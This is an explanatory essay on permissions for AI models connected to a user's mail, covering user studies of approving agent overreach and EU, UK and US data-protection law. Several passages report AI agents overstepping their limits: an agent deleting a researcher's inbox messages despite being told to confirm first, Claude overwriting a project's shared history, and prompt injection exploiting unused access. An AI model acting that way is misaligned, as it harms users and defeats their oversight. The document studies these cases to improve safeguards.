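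The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically for this group.

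| How the group handled permissions | Participants | Average prompts | Average time, including setup | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Decided what a model referred to them | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who decided on each action separately (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

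Participants postponed most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules prompted participants about 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133 of them, or 67%. People who had written no rules and saw every action approved only 40% of the overreach actions. The "allow" rules let through only 15 overreach actions.

It isn't clear why people approved more after writing rules. Part of the gap in approval rates comes from selection, because the wariest participants had chosen "never" for some categories and so didn't see those prompts. But selection doesn't explain the whole effect, because even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, 60% of the overreach went ahead in the rule-writing group, compared with 40% among those who decided on each action separately. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already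 taken precautions, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control.

In the group with the model, the model referred all seven overreach actions to every participant, and people approved 46% of them, so better detection would not have helped. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since users may welcome an action they didn't request once they hear about it. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because nobody had requested it, but at least 84% of each group approved it when asked.

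The private-data results are harder to interpret that way. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any necessary step. Ten of the 35 rule writers chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Of those 23, 17 then let the assistant read private messages. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because they could not have known in advance that "never" would block nothing necessary, but it gave them little protection in practice.

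Yan's study was a small simulation that lasted about eleven minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk. Some of the rule writers were also not randomly assigned, because the last round of recruitment placed everyone in that condition. The result held among the people assigned at random, though only 16 of them had written rules. Four categories are also very coarse. Maya might hesitate to allow all outgoing messages but be willing to allow replies to people she has written to before. Yan suggests that an interface could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and offer a narrower rule for the user to confirm.

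Even a decisive rule works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan also built a program that uses a language model to categorise MCP tools by their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. The tools in this test had honest descriptions, but a malicious tool could have a misleading one. An instruction typed to the assistant is weaker still. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox.

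Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, compared a wider range of designs. They built six permission assistants that involve the user to different degrees, and tested each in three scenarios. No design was best in every scenario, but they found that input from users can significantly improve privacy and security, and that help from AI can reduce the mental effort of deciding. In one of their examples, someone emails asking for the details of a family reunion, and the assistant cannot tell whether the sender is a relative, though the account holder may know at once.

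These tests used three synthetic responders in place of people. This made it practical to compare many designs, including how they perform when the user gets tired. But the results depend on how closely the responders resemble people, and Yan's participants behaved in a way few designers would have predicted. One of the Janus assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan notes that a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

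### How well software can predict the answer

If people approve too readily and write rules that settle little, software might instead learn what each person would allow. Wu and colleagues studied this with 203 US participants, who imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions about sharing data with tools such as a calendar, a bank or a travel service. There were four possible answers:

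- yes, always share
- yes, but ask me next time
- no, but ask me next time
- no, never share

The researchers planted unnecessary data requests in five of the 20 questions. They also asked participants about their privacy concerns beforehand and warned them on every permission question that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. People using a real product would probably be less alert.

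Participants still agreed to share unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they believed the task needed them, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged that it didn't. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary. Participants also made the opposite mistake, withholding Social Security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task required them. The researchers decided which data each task needed, so some of this "oversharing" may come from participants who didn't mind sharing.

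On average, more than half of people's answers were some form of "ask me next time", while 34% were "always share" and 11% were "never share". For email in work tasks, 54% of answers were "yes, but ask me next time" and 28% were "always".

Wu and colleagues combined two methods to predict whether a participant would allow or deny a request. They gave a language model a description of the participant and a record of their past decisions. They also used a system similar to those that recommend films, which based its prediction on the choices of people who had given similar answers. Together, the two methods predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy.

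That figure covers only the "always" and "never" answers, so the researchers tested the predictor on people who had already made up their minds. Always guessing "allow" would have been right for 69% of the 7,563 decisions in the test data. Without any of a person's past decisions, the predictor was slightly less accurate than that, at 66.9%. Decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

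The predictor would have allowed 15.2% of the requests that people refused, or roughly 350 disclosures in the test data. These false permissions are the most serious errors because a user cannot take back a bank statement that an assistant has shared by mistake. The predictor also refused 14.8% of the requests that people allowed, but these errors do less harm because the assistant can still ask the user.

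Acting only on confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but the predictor then covered just 26% of requests and left the rest to the user. Accuracy also differed greatly between people. Predictions were perfect for about one participant in eight, but for one person whose choices varied widely between topics, accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. The language model tended to follow the suggestion drawn from similar people even when that suggestion was wrong.

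Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, tested whether language models could predict people's privacy choices without seeing their past decisions. They gave nine models information about the demographics, technology experience and stated privacy attitudes of 1,000 real people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models then had to predict each person's answers to questions about sharing data, and the best was right 40.4% of the time. Most answers were on scales of four or five options, which are harder to predict than a choice between allow and deny, so the two accuracy figures are not comparable. Stated attitudes alone were often not the best guide to what a person chose, so a privacy questionnaire at setup would be a poor substitute for watching what Maya decides.

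### Whether a predicted yes is a decision

One argument for predicted consent is that the alternatives are poor. If someone approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it, her click reveals very little about what she wants. A predictor trained on choices she made attentively might match her wishes better, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Wu and colleagues argue that agents need automatic decisions because they access more data than anyone could reasonably review. People also often delegate decisions to one another. An executive who tells an assistant to handle routine invitations has made a real choice, even though she never sees most of the invitations.

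The executive in that last comparison chose to delegate, knows roughly what she delegated and can ask what was done in her name. If a provider turns on prediction by default, none of this may be true of the user, so the comparison supports less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says openly that Claude makes "permission decisions on your behalf". A user who switches the mode on has authorised those decisions in general. This is weaker than approving each one, but it is still her own choice, which a user who never noticed a change of default has not made.

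Knowing what someone would say is also different from having her say it. A neighbour may be certain that Maya would lend him her ladder, and be right, but if he takes it without asking, she has not lent it to him. Asking gives her a chance to refuse for a reason he couldn't have known, such as a broken rung. Similarly, Maya might normally let an assistant reply to tradespeople but be in a dispute with one plumber. If she has discussed the dispute only by phone, no record of her past approvals will show it.

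Anthropic's classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user's words authorised it. In tests on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, an early version missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for something similar. So a system can be much better than people at spotting dangerous commands, as the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests, and still be unreliable at judging what a particular person agreed to.

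Prediction could also entrench the habits it was meant to correct. If people agree to share unnecessary data, a predictor trained on their answers will share it for them and still be scored as accurate. That would conflict with the principle of least privilege, which limits access to what the task needs, even if the user would tolerate more. Once the software answers most requests itself, it also collects fewer new decisions to learn from, so a user's change of mind could go unnoticed for a long time.

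A prediction of what Maya would allow is evidence about her wishes, but it is not her decision. She can decide to let the software act on such predictions, but that permission covers only what she understood when she gave it. Data-protection law has separate conditions for valid consent. In product design, it makes sense for the software to block an action or ask Maya if it predicts that she would refuse, since a mistake takes a few seconds of her time. If it predicts that she would agree, it should proceed without asking only if she has chosen that arrangement and can undo the result. Under that arrangement, it could label the plumber's email, but it should not send him a reply without asking, because she could not undo that.

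## When an account holder's consent is valid in data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and the United Kingdom kept a close copy when it left the EU. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, including reading it, and a valid access token is not one. Three of the six bases in Article 6 matter most for an assistant: the person's consent, the need to perform a contract with that person, and the company's legitimate interests, provided the person's own interests do not outweigh them.

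These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a consumer assistant, the controller is normally the assistant provider. Maya is largely exempt because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, but her exemption does not extend to the companies that serve her.

### The consent test applied to an OAuth screen

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds that the controller must be able to prove consent and that withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains the test in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). An assistant provider might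 treat Maya's click on Google's consent screen as her consent to everything it does with her mail.

The requirement that consent be **unambiguous** is the easiest to meet, because Maya pressed a button. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, so a consent screen that listed each scope with its box already ticked would fail. Germany's Federal Supreme Court relied on that ruling in May 2020 when it rejected opt-out consent for advertising cookies, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB issues updated consent guidelines while German Federal Supreme Court follows*. Mondaq's *Undoing and redoing is still working* explains that scrolling or swiping through a page does not count as consent either.

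In *Planet49*, the Court also held that pressing the button to enter an online lottery did not amount to agreeing to cookies. By the same reasoning, Maya's click to connect Gmail would not be consent to model training just because the provider mentions training elsewhere in its terms.

**Consent must be freely given.** Maya can refuse to connect Gmail and still use the assistant for other things, so her choice is fairly free. It would be less free if the provider tied the connection to something the service doesn't need. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that works only if users turn on location tracking and accept targeted advertising. Editing photos requires neither, so consent to them is not free. A provider that let its assistant search mail only if the user also agreed to model training would have the same problem. It could not defend that condition by pointing to a competitor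 that doesn't impose it, because, as datenrecht.ch's *EDSA teilrevidierte Leitlinien zur Einwilligung* reports, only access to the provider's own service counts.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's use of data from other websites and apps, the EU Court of Justice held that a company's dominance doesn't rule out valid consent but is an important factor in assessing it. Users must be able to refuse individual uses of their data that the service doesn't need and still use the service, though the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without those uses.

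Consent must be **specific**, meaning that it covers a stated purpose. An OAuth screen meets this condition less well than the others, because a scope does not name a purpose. A parcel-tracking app's purpose is obvious from the product, but a general-purpose assistant's purposes have no obvious limit.

An assistant's provider could answer that the purpose is to carry out the account holder's requests, and that each request fills in the details. That answer is reasonably convincing when Maya asks for the plumber's invoice, but less so when the assistant summarises her inbox every morning or works out who her friends are, since she has made no request that explains why it is reading a particular message. The EDPB also considers consent no longer valid once the processing changes considerably. If Maya agreed in March to let an assistant answer questions about her mail, that consent would probably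 not cover a daily inbox review the provider added in November.

For consent to be **informed**, the guidelines require at a minimum that people know who the controller is, what each use is for, which kinds of data it involves and that they can withdraw. Google's screen names the app and the scopes, but the provider usually has to supply the rest. Google requires outside developers to do this in their own app or website immediately before they ask for consent, not only in a privacy policy, and to disclose any secondary use of the data. A provider that follows these rules has a much better claim to informed consent than one that relies on the OAuth screen alone. The GDPR requires language that an average person can understand, but not proof that Maya understood it. The evidence from phone permissions suggests that many people would not.

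**Consent must be easy to withdraw.** If Maya can agree with one click, she should be able to withdraw about as easily, and normally in the same interface. The controls in Google's settings and in the assistant's own menus can meet this requirement if she can find them quickly. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but the provider must stop processing the data and delete it if it has no other legal basis for keeping it. The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent, but the EDPB recommends refreshing it at appropriate intervals. Standing access, however, can continue for years without anyone asking Maya again.

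### Why a provider may not need consent

By clicking "Allow", Maya authorises Google to release her mail to the assistant provider. The provider still needs a legal basis for processing the mail. This can be its contract with her under Article 6(1)(b), because she asked for help with an invoice and the provider cannot help without reading it.

EU payment law is a close precedent. It requires a customer's "explicit consent" before an outside app reads their bank account. The EDPB explained in its Guidelines 06/2020 that this consent is contractual and differs from consent under the GDPR, and that such apps generally rely on the contract as their legal basis. No equivalent law covers mailboxes, but the arrangement is much the same, because a customer lets one company fetch data from another to receive a service.

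A provider cannot widen the contractual basis for processing by adding to its terms. The EDPB's Guidelines 2/2019, on contracts for online services, require the processing to be objectively necessary for the service, judged partly by what an ordinary user would expect. If a realistic and less intrusive method exists, the more intrusive one is not necessary. The Court was similarly strict in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, requiring the processing to be objectively indispensable to the service. Personalised content might be useful to Facebook's users, but it did not appear necessary, because the company could offer an equivalent service without it.

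For Maya's errand, this test is close to least privilege. The assistant needs to open the plumber's thread, but probably not every message that mentions a plumber. It is even harder to justify keeping a lasting profile of her correspondents in case it improves later answers. The EDPB accepts that personalisation can be essential to some services, but does not generally regard improving a service as necessary to perform the contract.

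The provider's choice of legal basis affects Maya's rights. She can withdraw consent at any time, but if the provider relies on contract, she would normally end the processing by no longer using the feature or by closing her account. A provider should choose the basis before asking for consent, because the EDPB considers it unfair to request consent and then fall back on another basis when the person withdraws. A button labelled "I consent" would mislead Maya if the provider intended to process her data whatever she answered.

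### Sensitive messages and further uses

Maya's 40,000 emails probably include clinic appointments, a union newsletter and messages about someone's religion. Article 9 prohibits the use of data on health, religious belief, political opinion, trade union membership, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. Performing a contract is not among the exceptions. For a private mailbox, the most plausible exception is explicit consent, which requires an express statement. The EDPB accepts a yes-or-no screen if the text makes clear that the person is consenting to the use of the data. A scope description that never mentions health or religion is unlikely to meet that condition.

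In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A provider that copied all of Maya's mail into a search index would be in a much weaker position than one that fetched a single thread. If applied strictly to email, the ruling could also require explicit consent for many ordinary mail programs, since they handle the same messages. It is unclear how strictly regulators would apply it to a provider that neither looks for sensitive information nor draws conclusions from it.

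The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects explicit consent to be difficult for AI agents unless people have a genuine choice. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* suggests that the choice might be genuine if the service works adequately without sensitive data, or if users can opt for more personalisation. It also notes that agents' complex data flows make it harder to explain what happens to the data and to remove it after someone withdraws consent.

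Using retrieved mail to train a model is a further purpose and needs its own justification. A provider could ask for separate consent or claim a legitimate interest. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, on AI models, accepts legitimate interests in principle, if the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. The Court, however, doubted that "product improvement" could justify Facebook's very extensive data collection. A provider that trained on a few excerpts after clear notice would have a stronger case than Facebook did, though email is more private than most of what people do on a social network.

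### How Gemini's connected apps use the data

Google says it uses data from the apps that people connect to Gemini to personalise the product with insights about them, to do things for them, and to improve Google services, "including training generative AI models, for everyone". It uses the data for training if the user's Keep Activity setting is on.

Google trains its Gemini models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini uses to answer a user's prompts, though it states that it does not train them directly on the user's Gmail inbox, Drive or Calendar. If an email is short or especially relevant, the summary may be the whole email. So most of Maya's 40,000 messages would stay out of the training data, but the plumber's four-line invoice could be included in full. Which messages are exposed depends on what she asks about, and people often ask an assistant about the messages that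 matter most to them.

Each of the three uses needs its own analysis under the GDPR. A contract can cover finding the invoice. It might also cover personalisation because, unlike in Facebook's case, the user has chosen a feature designed to personalise Gemini. Lasting inferences about the user's relationships would be harder to defend as necessary. Training models for everyone goes beyond what Maya requested, so Google would need separate consent or a legitimate interest.

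If Google relied on consent for training, Keep Activity would have to be off by default. A setting that was already on when Maya connected Gmail would not show a clear affirmative action, for the reason given in *Planet49*. Her consent would also be in doubt if she could not keep a record of her chats without allowing training, since people should be able to accept one purpose and refuse another. If Google relied on legitimate interests, the setting could be on by default, but Google would have to show that her interests did not override its own and give her a right to object.

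Google's wording is more informative than a bare reference to improving services. Guidelines 2/2019 list "improving users' experience" among the purposes that are usually too vague without more detail, but Google explains that improvement includes model training and says which material it uses. Google also warns that the data may touch on race, religion or health. This warning helps inform people, but reading it is not the same as giving explicit consent.

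Disconnecting an app does not delete data that has already reached the user's Gemini activity, so Maya would have to delete that data separately. If her consent were the only legal basis for keeping it, and she withdrew that consent, the GDPR would require Google to erase the data without making her use a separate setting.

Google sets stricter rules for outside developers. It bars them from training general AI models on Workspace data. It also generally forbids their staff to read the data unless the user has agreed to let them view specific messages or files, with exceptions for security, legal duties and anonymised data. Gemini's own privacy notice covers human review of data connected to Gemini. Google's rules therefore protect Maya's mail from model training more strongly when she connects another company's assistant than when she uses Google's own.

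Google offers the personalised connection only to "eligible users" and publishes the eligibility rules separately. The GDPR analysis is relevant if any of those users are in the EU, and the UK GDPR applies similarly to people in the UK.

### Minimisation and default settings as a form of least privilege

Consent does not remove a company's other duties. Under Article 5, the controller must collect data for specified purposes, not use it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation), and limit it to what those purposes require (data minimisation). Article 25 requires the controller to build these principles into its systems. By default, it may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data it collects, how long it stores the data and how accessible the data is.

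The ICO likens tools for controlling an agent's access to personal information to the principle of least privilege. It also tells organisations not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Some companies and experts the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may open, and perhaps to extend its access as it proves reliable. Others wanted the agent to have wide access from the start, because context helps it perform better. The ICO acknowledges their concern but still requires a justifiable reason for access.

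Minimisation governs the data that a company processes, while least privilege also covers access it never uses. Articles 25 and 32 weaken the argument that holding the `gmail.modify` scope is harmless as long as the provider's assistant opens only the plumber's thread. Article 25's default rule covers how accessible personal data is. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and a prompt injection could exploit an unused permission to leak data.

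Neither article mentions OAuth. Applied to an assistant's default scopes, though, they point to something like this:

- Connecting Gmail for search should request `gmail.readonly`, with `gmail.send` following only when the user first wants to send something.
- An assistant that helps with chosen documents should request `drive.file` before it requests the whole Drive.
- The provider should obtain a refresh token only if a feature the user has chosen needs access after the current session.
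- Background reading, long-term memory of the mail and model training should stay off until the user turns each one on, unless the provider can show that the chosen feature needs it.

The last point is stricter than some products' current practice, and a provider relying on legitimate interests would dispute that it applies to training. The first two are hard to object to, because Google already supports the narrower scopes. However, no scope exists for a single mail thread, so the law cannot require a provider to request one, and the provider has to limit what it retrieves in its own software.

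Data minimisation offers Maya little protection unless the company describes its purpose reasonably narrowly. If the purpose is "find the invoice", reading the rest of the mailbox is excessive, but if it is "be a helpful personal assistant", almost anything in the mailbox might be relevant. The ICO warns that organisations could set purposes broadly enough to cover every possible operation.

### What regulators have said about agents

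The ICO published its analysis in January 2026 as part of a series on emerging technology. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the analysis is explicitly not formal guidance. The regulator is developing a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which should be more authoritative. The ICO is nonetheless firm that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy, however independently those agents act. It also doubts that members of the public have the skills to govern an agent alone, so it expects suppliers to make their systems suitable before selling them. A provider would therefore struggle to argue in its defence that Maya could have changed the settings.

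The ICO's summary of the report also lists the concentration of personal information in assistants as a new risk. An assistant connected to mail, calendar and files can combine details that those services previously held separately.

In February, Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, published more technically detailed guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It calls for agents that collect only strictly necessary data, and warns against storing unnecessary data in memory by default or reusing data for secondary purposes without a legal basis. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes the AEPD as the first European authority to publish such elaborate guidance on agents.

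The guide's most concrete advice is a "Rule of 2", which security engineers first developed for web browsers. An agent may combine at most two of three features: it processes material from unchecked sources, it can reach sensitive information, and it acts without human supervision. The AEPD gives the example of an email agent that reads unchecked incoming mail, has unrestricted access to the user's sensitive information and sends replies by itself. The AEPD considers this configuration unacceptable because it combines all three features.

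The organisation can remove any one of the three features. For Maya's errand, the simplest change is to require her approval before the assistant replies. Alternatively, the assistant could reply automatically but lose access to the rest of her mailbox. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for security and also expects data minimisation. Its guide is for organisations and excludes domestic use, so it does not directly cover Maya's personal account, though the same three features are present when she connects it.

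The EDPB's guidelines on consent and contracts predate today's assistants but still set out the general tests at EU level. Much of the EDPB's recent work on AI has concerned a proposal to change the GDPR.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the aim of simplification but raised "key concerns" (EDPB, *115th Plenary meeting*, 2026), including one about a narrower definition of personal data. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped that change from the negotiating position it announced on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

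The new article on AI matters most for assistants. In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb argues that the Council's text would automatically treat the use of personal data in the context of AI as a legitimate interest that overrides people's rights, so companies would not need consent and would face "virtually no restrictions". According to noyb, the text also refers to people's existing right to object, but the group considers this no real addition. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* gives a milder account, in which the Council clarifies the legal ground for AI training while still requiring appropriate safeguards.

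If noyb is right about the text, a provider could train models on Maya's retrieved emails without asking her, and she would have to object afterwards. The safeguards that White describes might limit this, depending on how courts read them. Either way, the change would affect what a company may do with mail it already has. An outside assistant would still need a grant from Maya to access her Google account.

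Parliament has yet to agree its position. A joint draft from two of its committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest political group was divided. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the existing GDPR rules continue to apply.

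### California's definition

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines consent in nearly the same words as the GDPR, but is stricter in one respect. Agreement must be for a "narrowly defined particular purpose". Accepting broad terms of use does not count, nor does agreement obtained through a deceptive interface. Maya's click on a list of Gmail scopes may well fall short of that definition too.

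A Californian provider, however, needs consent less often. The state's law relies more on notice and on rights to opt out, for example from the sale of personal information, and does not generally require a legal basis before a company collects data. Collection and use must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose, which is a form of data minimisation that applies even if nobody has asked for consent.

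### Grant, consent and contract compared

The table uses the GDPR's rules for consent and contract. One click may both grant access and record consent, but the access grant and the consent each have their own conditions, and either can end without the other.

| | OAuth grant | GDPR consent | Contract as a GDPR basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it authorises | Access to the account for the operations that the scopes cover. It does not make later uses of the data lawful | Use of the account holder's personal data for the purposes they accepted. Sensitive data requires explicit consent or another exception | Use of personal data that is objectively necessary for the service the account holder requested. Sensitive data still needs an exception under Article 9 |
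| Who must prove it | The provider presents a valid token, and the account host checks it. The token does not prove valid GDPR consent | The controller must be able to show that the person consented | The controller must be able to show that a contract exists and that the service needs the processing |
| How it ends | The grant expires, or someone revokes it. Copies that the provider already holds may remain | The person withdraws at any time. Earlier processing remains lawful, but processing based on consent must stop | The contract ends or the provider has completed the service. The provider needs another basis to keep using the data |

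## Other people's data in a connected account

Maya can consent to what an assistant provider does with data about her. But other people wrote many of the 40,000 emails in her account, and some of those emails describe people who neither sent nor received them. The plumber's invoice contains his name, address and bank details.

Under the GDPR, she cannot consent for the plumber, since nobody can consent for someone else except in special cases, such as a parent acting for a young child. The provider can't rely on a contract either, because the plumber has no contract with it.

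### Why the household exemption covers only Maya

gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples of the household activity that the GDPR exempts, so Maya needs no legal basis to read the plumber's email or show it to a friend. However, the same recital keeps the law in force for companies that provide the means for such activities, which describes an assistant provider well.

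The exemption also applies only if the activity has no connection to professional or commercial work. If Maya ran a small business from the same Gmail account, she could herself become a controller for her customers' messages.

### Legitimate interests and the open-banking precedent

The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, and open banking shows how it might work. When a customer lets an outside app read a bank account, the records name everyone who has paid the customer or received money from them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 06/2020 on the interplay of the Second Payment Services Directive* (2020) call these people silent parties. They do not use the app, but it processes their data to perform its contract with the customer.

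The EDPB accepts that the app may have a legitimate interest in performing that contract. The silent party's reasonable expectations limit what the app may do, and the company needs safeguards, including technical measures that prevent it from using the data for anything else.

This reasoning fits Maya's errand well. A plumber who emails an invoice expects the customer to look it up, read it and answer it, probably with the help of software. The reasoning gives less support to an assistant that also opens two hundred unrelated messages, because the provider doesn't need those correspondents' data to answer the plumber.

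The EDPB is much stricter about further use. A payment app may not use silent-party data for any other purpose unless EU or national law provides for it. The app cannot ask the silent party for consent, because asking would require processing that person's data, which it has no legal basis to do. Most of the EDPB's reasons for this position apply to email.

| The EDPB's reason | Does it apply to email? |
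|---|---|
| The silent party has no relationship with the company | Usually. Some correspondents will have their own account with the same provider |
| The company needs the data only to serve its customer | Yes, for finding and answering messages |
| Financial data needs particular care | Yes. Email can include financial data and much else |
| The silent party cannot expect the further use, or know which company has the data | Yes. The plumber cannot tell which assistant Maya uses |
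| Payment law restricts the app to the service the customer requested | No. Mailboxes have no equivalent law |

Payment law stops a banking app from arguing that training a model on the data it retrieves is a legitimate interest. No equivalent law covers mail assistants, so the rule does not transfer directly, and their providers can still make that argument about retrieved email. But a provider would have to show that its interest outweighs the plumber's, and the other four reasons count against it.

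The EDPB's argument about consent is also weaker for email, because Maya could ask the plumber for consent when she writes to them. That might work for one invoice, but she could hardly ask everyone who has ever written to her.

The data Google shares between its connected apps and Gemini includes contacts' phone numbers, addresses and birthdays. Maya can switch off the model training described earlier, but the plumber has no setting to keep excerpts of his own messages out of it.

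Banking also has a better way to minimise the data shared. In one of the EDPB's examples, a customer who wants an overview of two months' spending ticks the details she needs, and the app requests only those fields for those dates. An assistant can similarly narrow an email search by date and sender, but the body of an email is free text, and Gmail's scopes would not enforce the narrower search.

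### Telling people that a company has their data

If a company obtains personal data from someone other than the person the data is about, Article 14 of the GDPR requires the company to notify the person the data is about. The notice must state, among other things, why the company is using the data and how long it will keep it. If the company uses the data to communicate with that person, it must give the notice by the first communication.

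An assistant's reply to the plumber is an obvious place for such a notice. One line at the bottom could name the provider and link to an explanation. A provider might object that Maya is the one communicating and its software only helps her. That is fair for a draft she edits, but less so for a message the assistant writes and sends by itself.

A provider would probably rely on Article 14(5)(b) for the thousands of people Maya isn't replying to. That provision lifts the duty to inform people where doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To notify these thousands of people, the provider would also have to extract their addresses from her mailbox, which would mean processing more of their data.

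Maclean, McDermott and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy and Payments*, pointed out that the EDPB's draft banking guidelines did not settle whether companies could use this exception for silent parties. One response to the public consultation, *Feedback on EDPB Guidelines 06/2020*, warned that companies might apply the exception so broadly that Article 14 became "effectively meaningless". The concern is as serious for email, because the plumber can't use his right to object to processing he has never heard of.

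### Sensitive data about third parties

Suppose Maya's sister Ana emails her to say that she is pregnant and hasn't told their parents. This is health data about Ana, so if a provider relies on explicit consent under Article 9, it needs Ana's consent, because Maya's covers only sensitive data about herself.

The EDPB tells payment apps that have no suitable exception to keep sensitive data out, for instance by not collecting certain data points. A banking app can leave out the description field of a transfer, but an assistant cannot easily exclude Ana's news, because software has to read an email to discover that it concerns a pregnancy. Google could filter the mail before releasing it, but it would then be processing the same health data itself.

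A provider can reduce its exposure by fetching fewer messages and drawing no conclusions about the people in them. I don't see how it could remove the problem entirely.

### Confidentiality of communications in Europe

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the communication itself, whether or not it contains personal data. With some exceptions, it requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications without the consent of the users concerned. The rule plainly covers an email on its way to Maya, but it is less clear how far it protects a message that has been in her inbox for a year.

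In 2017 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive. The EU's privacy regulators, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, responded with a proposal that fits today's assistants well. Their *Opinion 01/2017 on the Proposed Regulation for the ePrivacy Regulation (2002/58/EC)* (2017) started from the position that companies should not analyse messages without the consent of both sender and recipient. It then recommended an exemption for services that a user explicitly requests for individual use, including "virtual assistants". For these services, that user's consent would be enough.

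The exemption would not have covered profiling, advertising or any other analysis for the provider's own benefit, which would have needed consent from everyone whose data was involved. The Working Party added that people do not consent to such analysis merely by emailing someone who has accepted it.

Under that proposal, Maya could have had an assistant find and answer the invoice without asking the plumber, but the provider would have needed his agreement to train a model on his email. The opinion never became law, and the Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed regulation. But regulators working on email and on banking reached nearly the same conclusion, that a company may use other people's data to serve the customer who asked and for little else.

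### Wiretap law in the United States

US federal law gives correspondents less protection. The Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of a communication, but generally allows it if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The Stored Communications Act, which covers messages held by a service such as Gmail, lets a user authorise access to messages intended for that user and lets the service disclose a message with the recipient's consent. Maya's permission can therefore satisfy both statutes without the plumber's involvement.

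The company still has to show that its user consented. In June 2026, a federal judge let Wiretap Act claims about data collection in the Chrome browser continue, partly because Google had not yet shown that users agreed to it, according to *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026) in the legal newsletter Mealey's.

About a dozen states go further and require every party's consent for at least some kinds of recording or interception. Of these states' laws, the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 is used most often by plaintiffs against technology companies. Its application to assistants is uncertain, partly because one provision covers messages in transit and an assistant usually fetches mail after delivery. Courts also disagree about when software that helps one party counts as an outsider. Some treat it as that party's tool, like a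 tape recorder, while others ask whether the supplier could use the conversation for its own purposes. Under the second approach, a provider that can train on retrieved mail is more exposed to liability than one that has given up that ability by contract.

A pending case raises a similar issue for phone calls. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports that Californians accuse Google of using its contact-centre AI to listen in on their conversations with customer service representatives. Google has asked the court to dismiss the claims.

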